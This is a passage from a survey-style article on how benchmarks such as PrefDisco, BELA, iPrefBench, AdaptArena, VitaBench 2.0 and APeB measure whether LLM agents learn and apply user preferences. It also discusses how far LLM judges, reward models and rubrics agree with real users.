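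Shuffling the order of a user's earlier choices also made no significant difference. Ignoring order is correct when preferences are fixed. If they change, recent choices should count for more, but a model that ignores order would give outdated choices equal weight.

### Do models ask enough questions?

In the household tasks, the right question is usually obvious because the agent can see which drinks are available. *PrefDisco* (Li, Bose and colleagues, 2025) tested models that also had to work out what to ask about. The model has to solve a problem, for example in mathematics or medicine, and explain the answer in a way that suits the user. One patient may want reassurance in plain language, while another wants precise medical terms. Each user may care about some of 20 to 25 such attributes, and which ones matter also depends on the problem. The model has up to five turns with a simulated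 user, who answers each question truthfully and volunteers nothing else.

The researchers compared the explanation a model gave after asking questions with two others by the same model. For one, the model knew nothing about the user, and for the other, it received a full list of the user's preferences. If $A$ is how well an explanation fits those preferences, the score is

$$100 \times \frac{A_{\text{asked}} - A_{\text{generic}}}{A_{\text{told}} - A_{\text{generic}}}$$

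A score of 100 means asking worked as well as having the list, and a negative score means the generic explanation suited the user better.

Scores were negative for 29.0% of the 210 combinations of 21 models and ten problem sets. The highest score was 40, for Gemini 2.0 Flash on competition mathematics, and the lowest was −50, for OpenAI's o3 on logic problems. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better. Asking can do harm because the model may change parts of the explanation that already suited the user.

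The models asked an average of only about 1.5 questions. Conversations with more questions tended to produce better-fitting explanations (a correlation of 0.445), but this doesn't prove that asking more would help. When models had to ask exactly two, four or eight questions, asking more led to worse results on mathematics and science problems, while the gains on social reasoning problems persisted.

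Personalizing the explanations also made the answers less accurate. Models solved 65.2% of problems when they ignored the user's preferences, 61.8% when they had a list of them and 60.1% when they had to ask about them. Most of the loss came from trying to satisfy the preferences rather than from the extra conversation. A preference can rule out a model's usual method, for example when a beginner wants an explanation without advanced calculus.

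For PrefDisco, three people who judged which attributes were relevant to a sample of problems agreed only moderately, so a model could ask a sensible question about an attribute the benchmark treats as irrelevant. The benchmark doesn't test whether a model remembers the answers in later conversations, because each conversation starts without any history.

### Ten recommendations to the same customer

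BELA tests whether what an agent learns from a customer helps it later. In the main experiment, the agent serves the same simulated customer ten times, with a different type of product each time. It can ask any number of questions before recommending a product. The customer then comments on the recommendation, and the agent can see the whole conversation on later visits.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus. All five models did better than choosing at random or recommending the highest-rated product, so they made some use of the customer's answers. But none improved over the ten visits, and all did far worse than a model given a full description of the customer. Changing the form of feedback didn't produce learning either.

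In BELA, the models generally asked fewer questions on later visits, although their recommendations were no better. GPT-4o also appeared more confident by the tenth visit. Similarly, after preferences changed in PAHF, the agent that could only ask questions was often wrong but had stopped asking. The customer's preferences never changed in BELA, so changing preferences can't explain why the models' recommendations didn't improve.

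A flat learning curve could also mean that there was little to learn. Knowing that a customer has curly hair doesn't help an agent choose rice, although knowing that she cares about sustainability might. Yang and colleagues tried to show that improvement was possible by constructing a sequence of ten visits in which the regret fell from 45 to 0. For each visit, they searched by hand for a conversation with good questions and a lower regret than the one before, then added it to the agent's history. The sequence shows that an agent can find the best product, but it is weak evidence that the earlier conversations helped, because they selected each conversation for its lower regret.

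### Learning from choices

Choices require no explanation from the user, but each one reveals little. In the flight-booking task, five rounds of choosing among three flights have at most $3^5 = 243$ possible outcomes, fewer than the 624 possible users. So even an ideal learner can't identify every user after five rounds, though it may know enough to recommend the right flight.

Llama 3 70B, the strongest untrained model that Qiu and colleagues tested, improved from 45% accuracy after one choice to 58% after five. The ideal learner reaches 58% after one choice. Neither asking models to reason step by step nor describing the flights purely in numbers meaningfully improved performance.

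Qiu and colleagues got better results by training models on an ideal learner's guesses than on the right answers. For three small models, training on the flights that users chose raised final accuracy to between 53% and 62%, while training on the ideal learner's recommendations, many of them wrong, raised it to between 68% and 76%. The researchers had expected this. The right answers include the correct flight in the first round, before there is any evidence for it, so a model can't learn from them how to draw conclusions from evidence. The ideal learner's guesses show what a sensible agent would conclude at each stage.

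Tsvilodub and colleagues confirmed that the two kinds of training lead to different behaviour. A model trained on the ideal learner's guesses agreed with the ideal learner 84% of the time, compared with 69% for a model trained on the right answers. When the first model disagreed, it was also more likely to favour the ideal learner's second choice over its third. Van Steenkiste and Linzen report that models trained on its guesses about flights alone also did better at recommending hotels and real products from an online shop.

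### Comments on style and weaker signals

In *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested newer small models on the flight task, with up to 25 choices per user. Without training, the models were only 40% to 42% accurate, so older models are not the only ones that have difficulty learning from choices. The largest current models may not have this difficulty.

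The same researchers tested learning from comments. A simulated user has a set of preferences about writing style and comments on one or two of them after each reply. The model trains on these comments over 250 exchanges. It compares each reply with the one it would have given if it had already seen the user's comment, and adjusts towards the second. It also keeps a list of hypotheses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises the list as comments accumulate.

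An LLM judge compared the trained models' replies to new requests with the untrained model's replies. Models that learned from the conversations without writing down any hypotheses won 85% to 89% of the time. Adding hypotheses raised this to 86% to 90%, and adding conversation summaries as well raised it to 88% to 92%, so most of the gain came from the comments themselves. Some of the gain may reflect generally better writing, because a model can learn from one user's comments to write in a way that many users like.

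How a model updated its record of the user also mattered. In tests by Hwang and colleagues, models that kept one running summary and revised it after each batch of exchanges did slightly worse than models with no summary. The researchers attribute this to errors carrying over from one revision to the next and to recent comments overwriting older information that was still valid. PAHF also merges new feedback into existing notes, so it could have the same problems over a long enough period.

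Real users often don't comment explicitly. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* tests whether an agent can learn from hints in the user's next message. Words such as "incorrect" or "redo" count as a negative reward, and words such as "thanks" or "continue" count as a positive one. If the user changes the subject, the reward counts for less. The agent stores the user's stated preferences as notes and uses the rewards to adjust which notes it retrieves for that user.

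These signals are ambiguous. A user who writes "incorrect" may be complaining about a math error rather than an ignored preference. The system therefore learns less from a complaint if the agent had already retrieved a relevant note, on the assumption that something else went wrong. But a polite "thanks" after a poor answer would still produce a positive reward.

The researchers tested this with 60 simulated users, who each had 60 sessions of mathematics and programming with a small language model.

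| Agent | Tasks solved | Sessions that ran out of turns | Tokens written by the user per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 54.3% | 29.2% | 233 |
| Stored preferences without rewards | 52.0% | 44.3% | 188 |
| Written reflections after each session | 54.4% | 28.8% | 208 |
| Stored preferences with rewards | 55.2% | 26.4% | 194 |

The agent performed worse when it stored preferences without learning which ones to use, apparently because it retrieved too many and became hesitant or unfocused. Adding the rewards corrected this. Compared with written reflections, the rewards did not significantly change the number of tasks solved, but users wrote less. Slightly fewer sessions also ran out of turns, though this difference was barely statistically significant.

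It is less clear that the agent learned what individual users wanted. If it had, users with similar preferences should have ended up with similar learned profiles, but the correlation between preference similarity and profile similarity was only 0.04 across all pairs of users. The difference between the most and least similar quarters of pairs was clearer, so the profiles contained some information about users' preferences, but very little after 60 sessions.

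## Do agents that act in apps, shops and websites use what they learn?

Suppose a user who always walks asks an agent how long it takes to get from home to a nearby park, and the agent has to look this up on a map website. It can get this wrong in three ways. It may fail at the task itself, for example by never finding the search box. It may fail to infer that the user walks, and give the driving time. Or it may know that the user walks and still leave the website on its default setting. A single success rate doesn't distinguish between these failures.

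PAHF's shopping agent only has to choose a letter, so it can hardly fail at the task itself. Four benchmarks from 2026 use more realistic tasks. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a simulated iPhone, *AdaptArena* (Shin, Lù and colleagues, 2026) uses working copies of websites, and *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulates delivery, in-store and travel services. *APeB* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses logs of real purchases, but its agents rank products instead of using a shop.

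| Benchmark | Environment | Source of the preferences | Evidence the agent gets | Best result in the main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iPrefBench | Simulated iPhone with 26 apps | One invented user | Log of 3,051 past events, and answers to questions | 47.7% of 130 tasks |
| AdaptArena | Online shop, discussion forum and map website | Ten invented users with 12 preferences each | Recordings of past browsing | 15.6% of 480 tasks |
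| VitaBench 2.0 | 66 software tools for ordering and booking | 56 invented users with about 41 preferences each | Past chats and activity, which grow from task to task | 50.3% of 819 tasks |
| APeB | List of about 14 products | What real people bought in 5,648 shopping sessions | Up to 60 days of product views, purchases and videos | 27% for vague requests, 43% for precise ones |

The results in different rows are not comparable, because both the tasks and the rules for success differ.

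### Recordings instead of a live user

Shin and colleagues say that an ideal test would let an agent work with a user over a long period, learn from natural interactions, and then attempt new tasks. They gave up this design because it is costly and hard to scale, and because interactions that vary in length and content make it hard to reproduce. The concern about cost is plausible, since one full run of their agent took 10 to 12 hours on data-centre GPUs even without a learning phase.

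AdaptArena has two phases. In the first, a language model played the users and browsed websites, following instructions that stated a preference, such as a request for a travel time that said the user prefers driving. The researchers saved the screenshots as one recording for each of a user's 12 preferences. In the second phase, the agent being tested receives a new request that doesn't mention the preference and has to find it in the recordings. Two people who looked at a sample of the raw recordings identified the preference in 86% of cases, so the recordings usually contain enough evidence to identify it.

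Recordings give every agent the same evidence, so no agent can score better because it had a more revealing conversation. But an agent can't ask follow-up questions, such as whether someone who looked up one cycling route would also cycle 40 kilometres. No one can correct the agent either, so if it misreads a recording, it may repeat the mistake in every task that depends on that recording. PAHF rewards agents for noticing gaps in their knowledge and for revising beliefs after a complaint, but neither ability affects an AdaptArena score.

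The phone agents in iPrefBench can ask the user questions during a task, but they start the next task without the answers. VitaBench 2.0 also has a simulated user, but this user has instructions to answer questions about preferences with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide". The user also accepts any order that meets the explicit conditions of the request, so a user who loves durian will accept a mango dessert without complaint. Chen and colleagues restricted the user to stop it from giving away the answers, but as a result the agent never gets feedback on its mistakes. APeB has no user to talk to.

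The four benchmarks test whether an agent can use evidence about a user while it does realistic work, but none tests learning from feedback as fully as PAHF does.

### Doing the task, but not as the user wanted

iPrefBench scores the task and the preferences separately. Its user, Jordan Avery, makes requests that leave things out, such as asking for a table tomorrow at "my usual restaurant". The researchers classified every missing detail as either inferable from the log or known only to the user. Past bookings reveal the restaurant, but only Jordan can say how many people are coming tomorrow and when. One set of criteria checks whether the agent made a booking at all, and another checks whether each detail is right. A task succeeds only if the agent meets every criterion.

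| Agent | Actions completed | Inferable details right | Ask-only details right | Ask-only details the agent asked about | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 91.6% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% | 47.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 83.1% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 39.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 85.8% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% | 36.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | 69.2% | 40.1% | 23.9% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 77.6% | 67.8% | 33.2% | 25.7% | 31.5% |
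| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79.6% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.5% | 62.1% | 29.4% | 21.2% | 26.2% |

Claude Opus 5's drop from 91.6% to 47.7% is partly due to the difficulty of meeting every criterion in a task. The average task has about five criteria, and an agent with a 90% chance of meeting each of five independent criteria would meet all of them only 59% of the time. Still, the main problem was misjudging the user. Ning and colleagues reviewed two agents' failed runs by hand and found at least one personalization error in 89% of Claude Sonnet 5's failures and 84% of Qwen3.8-27B's.

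Sometimes the agent didn't notice a decision to make. Asked to book a trip for a few days, one agent accepted the app's default dates without considering that Jordan might want others. Another booked a Japanese restaurant without noticing that Jordan always chooses a type of seat. In other cases the agent noticed that a detail was missing but guessed wrong. One assumed that a ride "with friends" meant at most four people, when there were five. Another missed a preference drift and started recording Jordan's old morning run, although the log showed that Jordan had switched to cycling during the past month.

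The agents also guessed some details correctly. Kimi K3 asked about only 15.9% of the ask-only details but got 39.3% of them right, a gap too large to be explained by how the two figures are averaged. The researchers had tried to prevent this by choosing answers that differed from the apps' default settings where possible. Guessing also worked for some of the inferable details. Qwen3.8-27B got 35% of them right with no history and 63% with the 50 most relevant events, and giving it the full log did not raise its score further.

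iPrefBench separates failing at the task from misjudging the user quite well. It is less good at separating a failure to infer a preference from a failure to act on it. An agent that works out which seat Jordan wants and then forgets to select it gets the same mark as one that never worked it out. With only one user, the benchmark also can't show whether an agent that suits Jordan would adapt to someone with different habits.

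### Agents that guess when they should ask

The phone agents rarely asked questions, although they were instructed to ask when they couldn't settle an important detail from what they knew. Tasks had an average of 0.89 details that agents could learn only by asking, but the agents sent between 0.08 and 0.35 questions per task. In its written reasoning, Qwen3.8-27B often considered asking but then justified guessing instead. Agents asked 2.3 times as often when the option Jordan usually preferred was unavailable, so a visible obstacle prompted questions more readily than a missing detail did.

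Claude Sonnet 5 did much better when, in a separate step before the task, it listed what it couldn't determine from the log and asked about it. It asked about 85.0% of the details it could learn only by asking, up from 25.7%, and its full success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, higher than Opus 5's rate without the step. The agent could evidently formulate the right questions, but often didn't without an extra prompt.

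The change also led Sonnet 5 to ask more unnecessary questions. Before it, 60.4% of the agent's requests for information obtained a new detail that only Jordan could supply. Afterwards, only 42.5% did, and the rest covered things the agent could have inferred, didn't need or had already asked about. The success rate doesn't reflect this annoyance. But the agent still asked only 1.37 questions per task, which many people might accept in return for the right booking.

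Giving an agent more history can make it ask less, even when the history doesn't contain the answer. Qwen3.8-27B asked for 33.6% of the details it could learn only by asking, but this fell to 21.2% as it received more of Jordan's log. PAHF's question-only agent also stopped asking once it had notes.

In VitaBench 2.0, some preferences depend on circumstances that the agent has to find out. In one example, a user who can drink strong coffee in the morning but only weak coffee in the afternoon asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th. The agent has to find the rule in past conversations, notice that the request doesn't give the meeting time, and ask for it. Claude models scored 27.4% on these tasks, compared with 46.0% on personalization tasks. The score doesn't distinguish between models missing the rule and failing to ask about the time.

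### Finding preferences in a record

Shin and colleagues' agent for AdaptArena searches a user's recordings for the two that best match a request. A small language model then summarizes the preference those recordings suggest, and the agent attempts the task with that summary. The researchers compared this method with giving the agent other amounts of information about the user. The table shows results for three of the six models they tested.

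| Information given to the agent | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5-mini | Qwen-3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7% | 7.9% | 9.0% |
| Another user's recordings | 7.5% | 7.7% | 9.0% |
| The user's own recordings | 15.6% | 11.7% | 11.0% |
| All 12 preferences in words | 68.3% | 41.9% | 46.5% |
| Only what the task requires, in words | 82.9% | 62.9% | 66.9% |

Giving the agent another user's recordings worked no better than giving it none, so the small gain from a user's own recordings does depend on whose they are. But this was a harsh control, because the researchers swapped recordings between users with the most contradictory preferences.

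The table also shows that most of the difficulty was in working out the preference from the recordings. Gemini-3-Pro failed 17% of tasks even when it was given exactly the preference it needed. Its failure rate rose by 15 percentage points when it had to pick the relevant preference from a list of 12, and by another 53 when it had to work from recordings.

The search found a recording of the right preference 72% of the time, and most failures happened after the search. For preferences about which category of product to browse, the search found the right recording in 75% of single-preference tasks, but on average the agents' behaviour matched the preference in only 3%. Agents often sorted the products, for example by price, when the user's habit was to filter them. Tasks that combined two preferences were harder. Gemini-3-Pro's success rate fell from 22.9% with one preference to 8.3% with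 two.

Guessing can distort results for individual preferences. For example, some users save products to a wishlist and others to the shopping cart. In tasks testing this preference, the search found the relevant recording only 5% of the time, yet the agents' behaviour matched the preference 63% of the time. With two options, an agent choosing at random would match the preference half the time, so most of this success probably didn't come from using the recordings.

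VitaBench 2.0 poses a related problem over a longer period. Each user has 10 to 20 tasks in chronological order, with new chats and activity between them. Preferences change along the way, and about 20% of the activity is noise, such as orders placed for someone else. The agent does not always have to infer a preference. One user, for example, tells the assistant to prioritize watermelon when ordering fruit tea from now on.

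Chen and colleagues compared three ways of handling this material. The agent could read the whole history, keep a running summary of up to about 4,000 tokens, or search the history for the passages most similar to the request. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with each method, reaching 50.3% with the whole history, 45.4% with the summary and 43.0% with the search. It was also inconsistent, since with the whole history it succeeded in all four attempts at only 33.7% of the tasks.

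The summary raised scores in 14 of the 27 configurations tested, mostly for weaker models, but lowered them for all six of the strongest. Some models count twice because they were run with and without extended reasoning. One possible explanation for the split is that summarizing removes both noise that would confuse a weak model and details that a strong model could have used.

Average scores generally fell over the first ten tasks, whether agents read the whole history or used a memory system. Agents that learned effectively might be expected to improve as they saw more of each user. Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to longer histories and to errors that build up in memory. The later tasks may also have been harder because more preferences had changed by then.

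### Giving the agent the right preference

If an agent still fails when researchers give it the correct preferences, inferring them can't be the only problem. Researchers tried this on two benchmarks, with very different results. On AdaptArena, Gemini-3-Pro's success rate rose from 15.6% to 82.9%. On VitaBench 2.0, the best model families still reached only 51% to 53%.

VitaBench tasks often require several preferences at once. In one example, a user asks for a Cantonese-style sweet soup at room temperature, delivered to her home. The order has to meet seven conditions, including two she doesn't mention, which are that the soup must contain durian and the shop must have a rating of at least 4.3. An agent that knows a user's preferences still has to ask about missing facts, such as the time of a meeting.

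Chen and colleagues conclude that models have trouble applying preferences even when they know them. That is plausible, but the researchers didn't report a test in which the request itself stated every condition, so it is hard to tell how many of the remaining failures come from neglecting a preference and how many from ordinary mistakes with the ordering tools. When they had Claude Opus 4.6 classify the errors of two DeepSeek models, it labeled most of them as preference errors. That result depends on how well one model can diagnose another from a transcript, and the preference category doesn't separate failures to infer a preference from failures to apply it.

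In the same analysis, agents often chose popular or highly rated products over ones that suited the user. The benchmark's instructions for generating wrong options call for well-known brands, high ratings and competitive prices, so that an agent without information about the user will tend to choose them. This mistake is therefore probably more common in the benchmark than in an ordinary shop.

Shin and colleagues tried to separate knowing from acting more directly. An LLM judged whether the agent's behaviour in each run fitted the user's preference. Gemini-3-Pro's behaviour fitted the preference in 27.7% of tasks, but it completed only 47.4% of those. In the failures, it most often didn't stop properly (44%), kept repeating the same steps (27%) or couldn't carry out an action such as a click (21%). They conclude that an agent needs to infer the preference correctly but that this isn't enough.

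The judge assesses only behaviour, though, so the measure can't fully separate inferring a preference from acting on it. An agent that correctly infers that a user filters products, but can't get the filter to work, may look as if it never made the inference. An agent can also fit a preference by accident. The published figures imply that 12 of Gemini-3-Pro's 75 successes came in runs that the judge marked as not fitting the preference, so either some successes were lucky or the judge was sometimes wrong.

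The agent failed more than half of the tasks in which its behaviour fitted the preference, but the same model completed 82.9% of all tasks when it was given the preference in words. Poor browsing skills alone therefore probably don't explain the failures. Unless those tasks were unusually hard, some of the failures may have come from summaries that were vague or included irrelevant preferences.

### Predicting what real shoppers bought

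In APeB, the agent ranks products instead of operating a website, which removes most of the ways to fail at the task. Yang and colleagues took shopping sessions from a video platform that also sells products. In each session, a person searched at least twice, looked at many products and bought one within 30 minutes. The agent receives the person's history, one of their searches and the products they viewed, and must rank the purchased product at the top. The search is either an early, vague one, such as "campus ootd" (outfit of the day), or the last, precise one, such as "oversized long-sleeve".

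When the alternatives were random, GPT-5.2 ranked the purchased product first 95.9% of the time, because even a vague search was usually enough to tell it from unrelated products. When the alternatives were products the shopper had considered, the figure fell to 25.6%, compared with about 7% for a random choice among 14. GPT-5.5 did no better, at 25.4%. A test with only random alternatives would have made these models look almost perfect at personalization, when they were mainly matching products to search terms.

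On vague searches, history helped GPT-5.2 very little, raising its score from 23.8% with no history to 25.6% with 60 past records. UniSAR, a recommender trained on shoppers' records, improved from 14.1% to 25.9% with history, so the histories contain useful information. In a smaller test, giving two other language models shuffled histories lowered their scores by about two points.

Yang and colleagues also tried replacing the raw history with a list of preferences that GPT-5.2 had extracted from it. Two models did slightly better with the list, but GPT-5.2 scored 25.3%, against 25.4% with the raw history. The extracted preferences could have been wrong or incomplete, so this result doesn't show that GPT-5.2 knew the preferences and failed to use them. Researchers can give a model the true preference of an invented user, but for a real shopper they have only the purchase, which Yang and colleagues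 point out also depends on things like stock and the order in which the platform displays products.

Human performance suggests that even a careful reader of the evidence would fall far short of 100%. On a sample of 100 sessions, people identified the purchase 34% of the time from vague searches, compared with 25% for GPT-5.2. With precise searches, the figures were 40% and 38%. One reason for the low scores is that each session has about 13 alternatives to the purchase. With only one alternative, people were right in 88% of the pairs they could decide, and GPT-5.2 in 83%.

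A more precise search helped far more than the history did. Without any history, GPT-5.2 scored 33.4% on precise searches, 9.6 points higher than on vague ones, whereas adding 60 past records raised its score on vague searches by only 1.8 points. Yang and colleagues trace many of the failures to misunderstood requests. LLM judges rated the models' grasp of what the shopper wanted much lower for vague searches than for precise ones. An agent might gain some of the advantage of a precise search by asking shoppers what they had in mind, but APeB's recorded sessions don't allow this. Shoppers might not have been able to answer at the start, however, because they wrote their precise searches only after they had begun looking.

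## How are results scored, and who is the judge?

If an agent buys Priya a television, a program can check the purchase against her list of acceptable features, but if it writes an email for her, someone or something has to judge whether she would like it. Benchmarks score results in five main ways, and each introduces a different error.

| What decides | How it works | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
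| Exact rule | A program compares the action with the persona's written preferences | Rejects good actions the designer didn't foresee, and accepts lucky guesses |
| Multiple-choice key | The agent picks one of several prepared replies | Overstates how well the agent would do without the options |
| Reward model | A trained model scores each reply | Mistakes length, formatting or general quality for fit |
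| LLM judge | A language model reads the reply, often with notes about the user, and scores it | Overrates replies that look personalized |
| The user | The person says which reply they prefer | Gives different answers on different days, and takes time and money |

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) scores models' multiple-choice answers against a key, then has the models write their own answers to the same questions. Each of the 1,227 items combines one preference and one request with two situations. In one example, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee asks what to order at a market counter. In the first situation, the user can afford hand-poured coffee, so the preference should decide the answer. In the second, the user has only enough credit for the self-serve urn.

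Claude Opus 5 chose the right prepared reply in both situations for 66.4% of items, but its written answers were right in both for only 9.3%. The two figures follow different scoring rules, so they are only roughly comparable. Even on items where a model chose correctly in both situations, it relied on the preference in both written answers 72% to 92% of the time. Models may do better at choosing because one prepared reply already sets the preference aside, which they might not do unprompted.

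### How well do automatic judges predict what users prefer?

For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people supplied notes about themselves and questions they had asked ChatGPT. A model answered each question once with some of the notes and once without, and the person who had supplied the question said which answer they would rather receive. With instructions to use the notes where relevant, the answer with notes won 38.7% of comparisons and lost 41.9%. With instructions that encouraged as much personalization as possible, it won 34.6% and lost 49.3%. The researchers selected questions for which the notes made a large difference, so these figures don't describe everyday use.

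Automatic judges chose the personalized answers more often than users did. In the 291 comparisons where a person had a clear preference, people chose the answer with notes 45.0% of the time, GPT-5.2 chose it 67.2% of the time, and a reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, chose it 81.1% of the time. Both judges had access to the notes. GPT-5.2 matched the users' choices in about 58% of comparisons and Skywork in 52.9%. Always choosing the answer without notes would have matched them in 55.0%. An agent could therefore score higher with these judges by personalizing more, even if its users liked the answers less.

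People also disagreed with themselves. When ten of them repeated their judgments three days later, they chose the same answer 68.0% of the time, or 73.9% where their original preference had been strong. A judge can still do better than 73.9%. Suppose each judgment matches the person's settled preference with probability $q$, errors are independent and there are no ties. Two judgments then agree with probability

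$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which equals 0.739 when $q$ is about 0.85. A judge that knew the settled preference would match about 85% of the person's choices. This is a rough estimate, since it rests on only 46 comparisons.

A model trained on the participants' choices matched 72.8% of them. The number of headings and the length of the answer influenced its predictions most. Without information about how an answer used the notes, it still matched 67.0%. Much of what it had learned was therefore probably what people like in general.

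*Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (Zhang, Liu and August, 2026) found a similar bias using three hired raters. The raters considered 54.6% of personalized replies no better than generic ones, and all five LLM judges gave higher ratings than the raters did. The best judge's ratings correlated with the raters' at about 0.37. However, the raters were not the users, and their ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from asking strangers what a user would like.

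Several of the judges gave higher ratings to replies with phrases like "Given your interest in machine learning", but these phrases made almost no difference to the raters. The models that used such phrases most when writing also rewarded them most when judging, so an agent may score higher when its judge is built on the same model.

Judges can also mistake quality for personalization. Spohn and colleagues had an LLM judge rate how well replies from a small and a large model suited particular users. Neither model had any information about those users, but the large one scored 16% to 30% higher.

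LLM judges can do much better when they have something specific to check. In *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026), the judge compares a reply with what the user intended and rates how serious any errors are. Its ratings agreed closely with those of human experts, at 0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Benchmark designers who invent users can apply this by having the judge check each written preference separately.

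Researchers can also test a judge in ways that provide little evidence of whether users would agree with it. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) describes a check in which language models voted on whether the judge had followed its instructions. A judge can follow its instructions perfectly and still approve replies that a real user would dislike.

### Does the judge need to know the user?

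A judge without information about the user can only assess which reply would suit most people. *UXBench Pro* measures how much this matters, using 1,000 requests from real conversations in which users of a large Chinese AI assistant had expressed dissatisfaction. Each request comes with a profile of the user's age, education, region, life stage, device type, AI use and feedback habits. Seven assistants answered every request with and without the profile. A reward model then compared the answers, also with and without the profile.

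The researchers first tested the reward model on 800 pairs of replies where the assistant's logs indicated which one the user chose. It was right 76.9% of the time without the profile and 81.9% with it, close to the 82.7% that human annotators achieved. Eighteen general-purpose language models scored between 55% and 65% without the profile. The profile helped mainly when the replies differed in style. The comparison favours the reward model, which had trained on similar logs. The researchers also trained it on the assumption that users who ask for a new reply prefer it to the old one, which isn't always true.

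The judge preferred the unpersonalized answer in 62.5% of comparisons when it couldn't see the user's profile and in 54.8% when it could. Scrambling the profile removed 57% of this drop, so much of the drop came from having information about the right user. A benchmark that used a judge without the profile would therefore have made personalization look worse, although even the judge with the profile preferred the unpersonalized answers overall.

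The profile was less useful when there was earlier dialogue, presumably because an assistant can learn much of what it needs from the conversation itself. With the informed judge, personalized answers won about half of the comparisons when there was no earlier dialogue, but only 39.6% after four or more turns.

*UXBench Pro* also has a simulated user that continues each conversation, rates how it is going on four scales and decides whether to leave. Its results broadly agreed with the reward model's ranking of the assistants, but revealed differences the ranking didn't show. Claude Opus 4.8 solved users' problems about as often as most of the others, yet the simulated user abandoned 4.7% of its conversations, more than twice the rate for any other assistant. The simulated user's ratings also need checking, because in a separate test, one model playing the user kept all four ratings unchanged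 throughout 82% of conversations.

### Scoring criteria from a user's own writing

In *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation*, Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write a rubric, or list of scoring criteria, for each user. In their method, PARL, the model reads up to ten of the user's recent texts and proposes pass-or-fail criteria, such as (to invent one) "mentions the price early on". It discards criteria that the user's own past texts don't consistently meet. A new text's score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets. In training, the model gets a higher reward when a text by the user outscores imitations by other language models.

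The researchers then tested the rubrics on a more recent text by each user. The table shows how often a text met every criterion under one version of the method.

| Task | User's own text | Best imitation | Model without information about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews | 93.1% | 90.5% | 27.2% |
| Reddit posts | 84.8% | 77.0% | 21.9% |
| News headlines | 83.2% | 81.4% | 33.1% |

The rubrics easily separated the user's text from generic writing, but barely from the best imitations, which came from models trained on many people's writing in the same genre. Language models wrote all the competing texts, so a rubric might favor the user's text partly because a human wrote it. Applying one user's rubric to another user's reviews would show how specific it is to the first user.

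This test also doesn't show that users agree with the rubrics, because nobody asked them. For example, a person who writes two-line reviews may want an assistant to write longer ones. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that only users can ultimately define their own preferences.

A high score for the user's own text is not enough to show that a rubric works. When the researchers trained the model only to write criteria that the user's text would meet, the users' reviews passed 100% of the time, but so did reviews by a model given no information about the users. The method also needs enough writing from each user. With only two past reviews per user, the best imitation passed slightly more often than the user's own text.

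Other methods start from the user's judgments. *Beyond Borrowed Histories* (2026) builds a rubric from a user's annotations of role-playing conversations, then uses that rubric, unchanged, to score new ones. Annotations are better evidence of what someone likes than their writing is, but they take a lot of work to collect, and the test had only five users. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) uses a person's earlier choices between replies to predict their next choice.

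### What an average can hide

Suppose a method raises nine users' success rates from 70% to 75% but lowers a tenth user's from 70% to 40%. The average rises to

$$\frac{9 \times 75 + 40}{10} = 71.5\%$$

so the method looks like a small improvement. Another method that raised all ten users to 71.5% would have the same average without failing anyone. To tell the two apart, a benchmark has to report how many users got worse and by how much.

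In *UXBench Pro*, for example, the informed judge found that personalized answers won 62.8% of comparisons for users who often give feedback of both kinds, but only 38.1% for users who give a little. The overall figure was 45.2%, largely because most users in the sample rarely or never give feedback. Weighting five groups of users equally raises it to 49.9%. Personalization seems to help some groups and harm others, but either average could make it look as though personalization makes little difference.

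Results for individual users are imprecise because they are based on few tasks. PAHF's household test has 30 tasks per user, so if an agent's true success rate for a user is 70%, the measured rate has a standard error of about 8 points. Among 40 such users, the lowest measured rate would be around 52% by chance alone. Researchers would need more tasks or repeated runs to show that an agent really performs poorly for a particular user.

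Final accuracy also doesn't count the errors users face while the agent learns. Suppose two agents both start at 40% accuracy and jump to 80%, one after five tasks and the other after 50. Over 100 tasks, the first makes $5 \times 0.6 + 95 \times 0.2 = 22$ errors on average, and the second makes $50 \times 0.6 + 50 \times 0.2 = 40$. A test at the end would score them equally.

The faster agent may be worse if it asks more questions. If it asks one in every task and the slower agent never asks, it uses 100 questions to avoid 18 errors, which is worthwhile only if an error bothers the user more than about five and a half questions do. People will differ on this, so reporting errors and questions separately is more useful than combining them at a fixed rate. PAHF partly does this by measuring feedback frequency and cumulative error, and *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* reports the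 number of turns in a conversation alongside the success rate.

### Using a preference where it doesn't belong

An agent can remember a preference correctly and still use it at the wrong time. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for this with questions unrelated to the user's stored preferences, so any personal reference in the answer is unnecessary. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) also covers agents that keep returning to the same preference, reveal something private in the wrong setting, or use information the user has asked them to forget.

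Language models seem to count more facts about a user as relevant than people do. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether particular facts about a user should affect a reply, human raters said yes for about 20% of the facts, and language models said yes for between 40% and 60%.

Lu and colleagues measure this with what they call selectivity:

$$\Delta = \text{use when the preference fits} - \text{use when it does not}$$

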